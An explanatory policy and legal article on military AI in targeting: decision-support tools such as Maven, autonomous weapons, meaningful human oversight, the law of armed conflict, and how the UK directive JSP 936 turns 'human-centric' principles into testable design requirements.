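# Human-centric design of military AI: oversight, operator accountability and human rights law

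## Military AI, its operators and the law of attack

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment. Much of this work, such as forecasting demand for spare parts or running wargames, is far from combat, but the legal and moral argument centres on targeting, which means deciding what to attack and then attacking it. Targeting uses two forms of AI. A decision-support system makes recommendations, ranks options or summarises information for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The operator works with the system's output and approves or rejects a recommendation or launches a weapon. The commander has authority over the attack and the operators who carry it out.

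Armed forces commonly promise that their AI will be "human-centric". To judge that promise, readers need to know what the people conducting an attack see and do, and what the law requires of them.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving the attack, carrying it out and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. Armed forces divide the cycle into different phases, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four. In practice, these phases overlap, and forces can return to earlier ones.

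In the first phase, commanders and their political superiors decide what the attacks should achieve and which kinds of target their forces may strike. AI contributes little to these decisions so far, and Blanchard and Bruun judge its use for high-level intent "more of an aspiration than an actuality". Wargaming software may influence the decisions indirectly, because planners who use it see simulated outcomes of different plans and give the commander their interpretation.

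Decision-support systems have made the most difference in the second phase, in which staff find possible targets and turn them into an approved list. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO does this. Analysts locate something of interest, describe it and work out what it does for the enemy, and it goes onto a list of candidates. Other staff check that the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers then consider whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force) allow an attack. They place it on the joint target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff rank the validated targets, and the approved ones go to the units that will attack them.

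Software is best suited to the finding part of this work. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a US platform built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box on the screen around each possible target. The analyst then reviews the label. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. No analyst could read through all that material, so the screen shows only a small selection of it.

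Some systems nominate people rather than objects as targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that flags a person because their pattern of daily life correlates with that of other suspects. The analyst then has to check an inference, which is much harder to verify by eye than a picture of a vehicle. Sari notes that checking the quality of intelligence has proved harder to automate because the credibility of a source is difficult to assess with formal rules. AI can also inform estimates of harm to civilians. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool in which a targeting officer confirms or rejects data that the AI has added. The data can then be used in the check for collateral damage.

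In the third phase, someone chooses a weapon and uses it. A Maven user who selects a detected target can see nearby aircraft and other strike assets, ranked by an algorithm, and compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Before firing, a NATO unit must still obtain "positive identification", which is confirmation by sight, electronic sensors or other means that what it is about to strike is the validated target. When a target turns up too late for the full procedure, staff apply the same criteria in a shorter process, which the US Department of Defense (2018) divides into find, fix, track, target and engage.

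Autonomous weapon systems belong only to this third phase. Their users know the search area and target type before launch, and some can watch what happens afterwards, but the machine matches an individual object to that type and strikes it.

In the last phase, assessment, analysts study imagery taken after the strike to judge whether it worked, and AI can help by picking out damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the whole workflow runs through Maven, from analysts to the people who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. A mistaken assessment can therefore carry over into the next round of targets.

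The benefit of all this is speed. Probasco reports that in exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a war, and it concerns efficiency rather than accuracy. Army leaders now want units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

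### Two kinds of system, and the space between them

In principle, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are easy to tell apart. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a general decision in advance (radars of this type, in this area, for the next two hours) and the weapon determines the specifics of each attack, whereas the user of a decision-support system decides those specifics. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

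The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. According to Sari, this loitering munition searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Autonomous weapons need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not select a target.

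The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by whether a human makes the decision. The American Patriot air-defence missile can fall into either category, depending on which mode its operator is ordered to use. It has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

Haste further blurs the line between decision support and a decision made by the machine. Suppose an operator approves each target on a machine's list within seconds. This is formally decision support, because a person approved every target, but the operator may have become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver", partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral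 Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote, adding that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. These claims are compatible only if the time is saved in collecting and sorting the data, and the person still has enough time to think about the result.

States have run into the same difficulty in Geneva, where a UN group of governmental experts is negotiating over autonomous weapons. Its draft text of June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while their human operator takes no part. Some delegations have objected to wording of this kind because one nominal human step, such as rubber-stamping whatever the machine proposes, is enough to take a system outside its scope. Sari accepts this concern. He proposes reading "select" broadly, to include identifying and otherwise narrowing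 down targets, and then asking which of those tasks people do and which the machine does. That is a better question than whether a person was present, but the division of tasks doesn't show how well the person did their part.

The one real difference between the hurried approver and the user of a Harpy is that only the approver has a specific target on the screen and could reject it, given time and information.

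### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify these weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the repeating sequence of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve the target before the weapon fires. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon acts after activation with no one able to step in.

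*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, roughly matches the first two terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. It gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each engagement. The same aircraft would change category if its owner changed only the procedure.

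A harder case from Just Security asks what the person in the loop has approved. Under the Pentagon's rules, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it's unclear whether the operator's choice still covers each tank it finds.

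Some officers think the term "human in the loop" is misleading. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and former AI ethics chief, who says that the presence of a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". A loop drawn around the last few seconds of a Harpy's flight contains no human, but one drawn around the whole operation includes the staff who chose the area, the hour and the type of radar. Deveraux concludes that humans are always in control of such weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them.

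The objection is right about the vocabulary and usefully directs attention to the planning stage, but its conclusion is too strong. If a wide enough loop always has a human in it, then "in control" describes a careful launch and a reckless one equally well. A narrow loop can also mislead, since a person approving strikes every few seconds is certainly in it. The loop terms describe only when a person can intervene, not whether that person knows enough to do so sensibly.

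### The rules that bind an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs how attacks may be made. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

- **Distinction.** An attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and only while, they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are enemies who are wounded or surrendering. A gun crew may fire on an enemy ammunition lorry but not on the baker's van behind it.
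- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attacker may not launch an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander may not flatten an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry on its roof.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide upon an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who has a week-old report that a house is an enemy command post, and a drone free to look at it again, should send the drone first.

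Being on a target list does not satisfy any of these rules. NATO expressly tells its staffs that calling something a "target" does not mean they may lawfully attack it, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

Human rights law, which governs what states owe people within their jurisdiction in peace and in war, is stricter about killing than the law of armed conflict. It permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, according to an ICRC working paper on autonomous weapons (2026). A soldier in battle may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer must arrest a suspect if he can do so safely. Which standard applies to a given military operation is often disputed.

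The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari cites the British military manual, under which responsibility for precautions runs from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack goes ahead. An operator with real power to reject a machine's recommendation would seem to meet this test.

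Sari also divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and establishing that this particular object is the one in question. The last task matters a great deal for AI, because an attacker who knows that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives must still establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

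Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagree about when all this must happen. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that task to a machine. In its view, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must first assess every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, which is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target the weapon has not yet found. He argues that some verification takes place in the machine after launch, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against delegation.

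Decision support raises a less obvious version of the same problem. The operator who approves a target in a yellow box has legally made the decision. But software gathered most of the information, and the operator may have had no practical way to check it in the time available. The central question in this subject is whether a person who relies on a machine's judgment in this way still makes the decision for which they are legally accountable.

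## What "human-centric" means in defence policy

Governments often respond to concerns about operators relying on machines by promising that military AI will be human-centric. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recognised the need for a human-centric approach in a resolution on military AI. Policymakers use the term in three ways, depending on which people they have in mind. It can mean concern for everyone a system affects, including the people it helps to attack. It can mean design around the user. It can also mean that a responsible human decides when and how to use force and is accountable for the result.

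A policy can be "human-centric" in one sense and fail in another. A targeting screen may suit the analyst who uses it without making the people under the drone any safer. A commander may accept full responsibility for a strike even though nobody on the staff understood the software used in it.

### Everyone a system affects

Britain's official definition of "human-centric" is unusually broad. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under human-centricity, the ministry must assess an AI system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. It must also treat with respect everyone who works with the system or is affected by it, expressly including civilians and "targets of military action".

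It's not obvious what respect means for a person whom the armed forces intend to kill. The ministry wants the effects on people to be "as positive as possible", with priority for life and wellbeing, but "while taking account of military necessity", so the principle permits attacks. Presumably a target at least keeps existing legal protections, such as safety from attack after surrendering, and developers should weigh harm to that person against the benefits. *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, supports this reading. It describes the principle as a call for cost-benefit analysis that covers adversaries and wider society, "not just the operator", and lists seven areas to consider, from physical safety to food and climate.

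The British principle is weak because it requires an assessment but sets no limit on the outcome. The ministry accepts that using a system may be unethical if the harm outweighs the benefit, but also that not using AI may sometimes be unethical. A team that weighs the effects honestly therefore complies, whatever it decides. The ministry also does not rule out AI in weapons. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but people can provide this by setting the weapon's limits in advance. Its example is a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. An ethics panel advised the ministry on the principles but had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

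The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws firmer conclusions from a similar starting point. Its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* sets out a "human-centred approach" that considers at least the people whom military AI may affect and the duties of those who use it or order its use. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also suggests that armed forces build decision-support tools specifically to protect civilians, such as software that tracks where civilians are and alerts troops to their presence. These proposals concern what armed forces build and use, whereas the British principle mostly concerns what they take into account.

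The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, first published in 2019, also relies heavily on the idea of a responsible human. Its human-centred approach "starts with" the obligations of the people who fight, because the law of war protects civilians largely through the judgment of attackers. If that judgment becomes a formality, civilians lose much of their protection, even though the rules haven't changed.

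### The user

Human-centred design is an engineering practice that builds and tests a system around its users' needs and limits. Defence ministries rarely use "human-centric" for this, but they have adopted parts of the idea under other names. Britain's principle of understanding requires personnel to understand the systems they work with well enough for their role, including where a system should not be used and how it might fail. The ministry wants systems designed to be understandable, so that training does not have to make up for an opaque product. Where a model is too complex to explain fully, the people accountable for it must at least be able to audit the system or its outputs.

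*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the latest text from a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, gives more practical detail. It calls for relevant personnel to take an active part in development and testing, and for operators to have a structured familiarisation period before they use a system on operations. It lists fatigue among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate, and invites industry to address user-interface problems early.

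Designing around the user does not automatically help anyone else. Users generally want faster work with less effort, and the Maven platform provides this by putting everything on one screen. But the awkward handovers between the older systems also gave people chances to notice mistakes. The ICRC's 2019 paper suggests that decision-support systems may need to work at "human speed" to preserve judgment. The operator's interests match those of the people under attack only if designers treat time for checking as something the operator needs.

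### The responsible human

Deveraux's Army War College monograph proposes a human-centric framework for autonomous weapons, built around the people who plan and authorise an attack. Its four pillars are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. He argues that Pentagon policy closely controls the development of these weapons but gives commanders very little guidance on when they may use them. He notes that the directive on autonomy in weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without explaining what a commander has to do.

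Certification would put one organisation, such as the Army's Fires or Aviation Center of Excellence, in charge of doctrine and training for these weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification through academic work and graded simulated missions, as soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes already do.

Authority concerns who may release a weapon and what they must do first. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, because that would turn a battlefield tool into a strategic weapon that forces rarely use. A joint task force or division could control the weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.

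The department could restrict the weapons by forbidding attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian traffic. Deveraux thinks permitting only a few unmistakable kinds of target would make the weapons much less useful. He would leave most limits to a planning checklist, in which staff specify flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

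For Deveraux, accountability covers what happens after a weapon hits an unintended target. He considers such errors inevitable if armed forces adopt these weapons. He proposes compulsory reports, investigations by teams with technical expertise, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. A commander or operator would not necessarily lose their job over an error. The lessons would go to those who develop, train with and use the weapons, but he gives the people harmed no part in the process.

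His boldest claim, about authority, is that when a trained and certified staff has planned a legal engagement, that planning satisfies the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He draws on Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who argues that an attack meets the standard if the use of the weapon follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work considers direct control over every step impractical and too great a burden on people in combat. This is reasonable, since nobody expects a gunner to steer a shell in flight, and the most important choices often come hours before a launch.

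But Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to adopt his wide definition of the loop, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every weapon would then count as being under human control, whatever the staff had done.

The planning test is better because an uncertified staff would fail it, but a certified staff can pass by following a process, even if they couldn't foresee what the weapon would strike. Suppose one certified staff allows a weapon ten minutes over a military airfield and another allows it six hours over a busy road. Unless a separate restriction stopped the second mission, both staffs could complete the checklist and claim to have exercised appropriate judgment. Deveraux requires the engagement to be legal, but its legality depends partly on the quality of the judgment he is trying to define.

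Two of his own examples help show when planning is enough. In 2018 the US delegation to the UN described a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole area is a military objective, so the planners have largely settled what the weapon may hit, much as they would with artillery. The other example is the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, an American weapon that searched an area for its own targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas and longer missions. Those leaders evidently treated control as a matter of degree, and did not think that a human decision to launch gave them the same control over every search.

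### Four sets of principles

Official principles generally require a human to answer for military AI, but they differ more on whom they protect. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The American list of 2020, which the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* explains, is similar but shorter: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The REAIM text of 2026 builds on the 2023 Call to Action from The Hague and the 2024 Blueprint for Action from Seoul.

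| Principles | Who is protected | Who must understand the system | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Everyone affected, including civilians and targets of attack | "Relevant individuals", as their role requires | People with clearly defined responsibility at every stage |
| NATO, 2021 | No group named; the principles cite humanitarian and human rights law and promise to reduce bias | No one named; systems must be "appropriately understandable" | Humans, with no office specified |
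| Department of Defense, 2020 | No group named; a promise to reduce bias | "Relevant personnel" | Department personnel |
| REAIM, 2026 | Civilians, as possible beneficiaries; states should consider humanitarian risks | Operators and their chain of command | States and individuals, not machines |

Only the British principles expressly include concern for the people under attack. Under the other policies, those people's protection comes mainly from existing law, which none of these documents replaces.

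The British and American principles are internal policy. A ministry can order its staff to follow them and refuse to field a system that breaks them, but outsiders generally can't enforce them. In Britain, each major budget-holding organisation must have an officer responsible for putting AI ethics into practice, and a separate ministry instruction, JSP 936, turns the principles into working requirements. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office promised on its *Responsible AI* page, still online in September 2025, not to develop or deploy AI that departed from the 2020 principles.

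NATO's principles are a commitment among allies and a "baseline" for their national policies. NATO has a review board to help put them into practice. The REAIM document is a declaration, and its recommendations are worded as an invitation to governments, companies and others. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 states that have endorsed it, which do not include the United States or China.

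### American policy since January 2026

The standing of the American principles became less certain on 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department must also use models free of supplier policies that could limit lawful military applications. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, but did not mention the 2020 principles.

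Defense One (2026) counts "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate. That goes a little beyond Hegseth's text, which lists obstacles to data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. But his list also includes testing and certification, on which all four sets of principles in the table rely, and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "any lawful use" rule lets the department use a supplier's model for anything the law allows, whereas the British ministry asks separately whether a use is ethical.

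President Trump followed on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The new policy has four pillars:

- *Adoption* tells agencies to bring in AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers.
- *Adaptation* favours commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers.
- *Assurance* requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system without the government's approval, a demand widely linked to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.
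- *Accountability* prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance at every level.

Trump also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days.

The memorandum does not use the term "human-centric", but its emphasis on the chain of command fits the idea of a responsible human. The duties under its accountability pillar mostly concern the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. The memorandum mentions civilians in war zones only in its opening claim that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them.

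The government argues for speed on the grounds that caution also carries risks. According to the White House, earlier rules slowed adoption and created dependence on single suppliers, while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If AI does make strikes more precise, delay could lead to avoidable deaths among civilians as well as soldiers, but neither Hegseth nor the White House offers evidence of how large the benefit of greater precision is.

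Critics object mainly to what the administration removed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that a framework published with Biden's memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, marked others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable. But it orders a new governance policy within 90 days, so how strong the objection is depends on what that policy requires. A classified annex will make this harder for the public to judge.

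Specialists disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritising governance to prioritising adoption. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and approves of making commanders accountable, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz is right that humans still answer for the use of AI, but the checks a system must pass before use have changed more.

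The argument about speed also mixes up how quickly the department fields software with how quickly people decide on attacks. The ICRC's worry about "human speed" concerns the decisions. Hegseth's strategy covers both. It requires measures of deployment and of "operational cycle-time", and it includes a project to develop AI agents for work up to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. Fielding a well-tested tool sooner need not leave operators less time to think, but shortening the targeting cycle may.

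## Turning the principle into design requirements

Before engineers can build a "human-centric" system, someone has to turn the principle into requirements that a team can build and test, such as a screen that shows how old an image is. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) reports that in civilian government, principles such as transparency and human oversight rarely become requirements that a buyer can put into a tender.

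The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that sets out a procedure for turning the principle into design requirements for military AI. It covers systems ranging from object-recognition software to language models used in personnel work, at every stage from early research to disposal. It contains no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry judges compliance by how a system does its job rather than what the job is. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

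In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to follow as far as they can. A team that cannot comply with a "must" may adapt the requirement if it assesses and manages the extra risk.

| Step | Teams must | Teams should |
|---|---|---|
| List the people affected | Identify everyone who interacts with the system or feels its effects, including civilians and targets | Consider physical safety, health, food, access to information and other aspects of human security |
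| Assess the impact | Assess the effects on each group, in every mode and at every level of autonomy | Show that the benefits of using AI outweigh any wider harm, even in an attack |
| Apply human-centred design | Identify users, write requirements with pass marks, and involve users in development and testing | Build interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour |
| Allocate functions | Analyse which tasks people and AI do, leaving no accountability gap | Identify other sources of information for an operator who receives AI "advice" |
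| Fix the operational design domain | Define the approved conditions, test across and beyond them, and monitor them in use | Collect evidence of how much of the domain the tests covered |
| Rate and approve | Assess ethical risk at the start and after major changes, and rate every use | Base the level of approval on the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Monitor and halt | Monitor performance, and withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds | Have a specialist make extra checks on output that supports risky decisions |

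The compulsory steps mostly concern analysis, testing and approval. Many of the measures that would help an operator question a particular recommendation are only advisory, including a clear interface, a second source and a specialist's check.

### A tool that ranks buildings

Suppose a headquarters wants software to help find buildings that the enemy is using in a contested city. The tool takes in drone images, intercepted signals and written reports. It scores each building by how likely the enemy is to be using it and lists the highest scores first. An operator reviews the list and passes some buildings to a commander, who decides whether to attack. The tool has one mode that ranks only buildings analysts have already nominated and another that searches the whole city.

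The team begins by listing the people affected. Operators, the commander and the troops who need the strikes are easy to name, but the list must also include residents, neighbours, patients at a clinic on the ground floor and any enemy fighters inside. Part 2 of the directive, a risk-assessment toolkit, can help with this. The public cannot read the toolkit, as *Supporting Resources* notes, but *The UK's AI Principles*, a training page made with the ministry's research laboratory, reproduces its five opening questions. These cover what the team wants to achieve, why it needs AI, whom the system might affect, where people will use it and how it might fail. Under the first question, the team records any human decision that the AI will replace, support or inform. The last question also covers misuse and the consequences of not using the system.

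The next step is to assess the impact on each group in both modes. A single accuracy figure for the tool would be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example, the tool flags 90% of the buildings the enemy is using and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If analysts nominate 100 buildings and the enemy is using half of them, the tool flags about 48, and 45 of those flags, or about 95%, are correct. If it instead searches the whole city, where the enemy is using 100 of 10,000 buildings, it flags 585, and only 90 of those flags, or 15%, are correct. The other 495 are buildings the enemy is not using, and most of their residents faced no risk from the tool when it checked only the buildings analysts nominated.

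Human-centred design then requires the team to find out who will use the tool and what they need. Operators must take part in development and testing, including tests of software updates and retrained models. A useful trial of this tool would have tired operators use it at a realistic pace, with some wrong recommendations mixed in.

A footnote in the directive counts anyone affected by a system as a "user". Read literally, it would give residents of the city a part in testing the tool. A headquarters is unlikely to invite them during a war, but a specialist in civilian harm could represent their interests. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe a Dutch method for building law and values into working systems in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. They list the involvement of citizens in a mission area as an unresolved issue.

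Function allocation means deciding which tasks the machine does and which a person does. The tool collects data and scores buildings, the operator checks the evidence, and the commander decides. Somebody also has to choose the score at which the tool flags a building. Suppose a higher cut-off reduces wrong flags from 5% to 1% of the buildings the enemy isn't using, but finds only 60% of those it is using. In the citywide search, the tool would then flag 60 buildings correctly and 99 wrongly, and miss 40 enemy positions. Choosing between the two settings means weighing danger to civilians against danger to troops. If nobody is assigned that choice, a programmer will probably make it by default. Heijnen and colleagues warn against leaving developers to decide how a moral value should affect a system's behaviour, and want the design team to settle such questions beforehand.

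The directive requires this analysis to ensure that there is "no accountability gap", by which it means that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Accountability is easier to satisfy on paper than control, since the team can write a name beside every task. But an operator who has 30 seconds to "check the evidence", and no access to the original images, is accountable for a job nobody could do properly. The team should therefore record the information, time and authority that each named person will have. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that responsibility doesn't rest on the operator alone, and requires named people for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data.

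The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers designed the system to work and have shown that it does. For the ranking tool, it might cover a particular type of city, named sensors and images less than six hours old. The team must test the tool throughout this domain, including at its edges, and show that it behaves safely outside the domain, which might mean refusing to score a building hidden by smoke. The directive also warns that AI can make mistakes inside its domain, so each building still needs checking.

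Software is often used for purposes it wasn't developed for. Kainos, a technology company that worked with the ministry's laboratory on applying its principles, held workshops on the harm that using AI outside its original context could cause. For example, a ranking tool trained on isolated military bases could confuse a bakery with a supply depot when used in a city, because both may receive lorries at night.

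The team then rates the ethical risk by its likelihood and impact. Minor and moderate risks usually stay with the organisation running the project. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. The directive also singles out AI used in "kinetic effects", broadly meaning physical attacks, and AI used in novel or contentious ways. It doesn't settle whether a tool that only advises on attacks falls under "kinetic effects", but ranking people's homes as targets would surely count as contentious.

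The directive's method for setting the level of approval is flawed because it uses residual risk, meaning the risk left if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. The ranking tool's main safeguard is the operator. A team that assumes operators will catch most mistakes can give the tool a lower risk rating, so that a less senior official approves it, before anyone has tested that assumption. It would be safer to measure how many mistakes operators catch before rating the risk.

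Finally, someone must monitor the tool and halt it if necessary. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The team has to set those bounds. For example, it could have specialists recheck 20 approved buildings a day and stop the tool if more than one lacked adequate evidence. A halt is realistic only if the headquarters can still work without the tool, so the directive's call for training in "reversionary ways of working", or falling back on older methods, is important.

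### Three requirements that testers can check

The directive obliges teams to write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, but lets the teams decide the content. For the ranking tool, three of these requirements could read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

1. Before an operator can pass a building to the commander, the screen must show the newest image and its age, every source behind the score, the strongest evidence that the building is civilian, and a warning if any input falls outside the operational design domain. *Test:* on cases they have not seen before, at least 90% of operators can state the age of the newest evidence and the best reason not to attack.
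2. The tool must allow at least ten minutes for each review and hold back further buildings until an operator is free. It must never forward a building that nobody has reviewed. *Test:* the tool keeps to these limits when testers send it three times the expected number of cases, and operators working at this pace catch at least 95% of the errors that testers have planted.
3. For each building, the tool must log the score, the software version, the inputs, what the screen showed, who reviewed it and for how long, and what they decided and why. Operators must not be able to alter the log. *Test:* an investigator who was not present can reconstruct 20 randomly chosen decisions from the log alone.

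The second requirement would slow reviews. Four operators taking ten minutes per building could review 24 buildings an hour, so they would need just over a day to get through the 585 flagged in the citywide search. At the 72 seconds per building implied by the US Army's ambition, they would finish in about three hours. A commander who needs the list sooner can add operators or raise the cut-off, and either choice is visible. Without a limit, operators would probably spend less time checking each building instead.

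The test includes planted errors because giving operators ten minutes doesn't guarantee that they spend the time thinking. If operators miss too many of the errors, the team has to change the screen, the time allowed or the division of work. Experiments are needed to find out how much such changes improve operators' decisions.

A supplier has to deliver these features only if the buyer asks for them. Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the ministry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that recent reforms have made buying faster without necessarily addressing what is distinctive about AI, and recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works.

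### Legal review under Article 36

Design requirements can also come from a legal review. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out many of the rules on attacks, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty, while the United States is not but reviews new weapons under its own policy. The treaty does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the result.

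Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The words "in some or all circumstances" matter for AI because a system that reliably recognises warships at sea may be unable to tell a military lorry from a civilian one in a city. Reviewers therefore need to know the system's operational design domain and how people will use it. If they assume people will have ten minutes for each check and the headquarters later allows one minute, the review does not cover the way the system is actually used.

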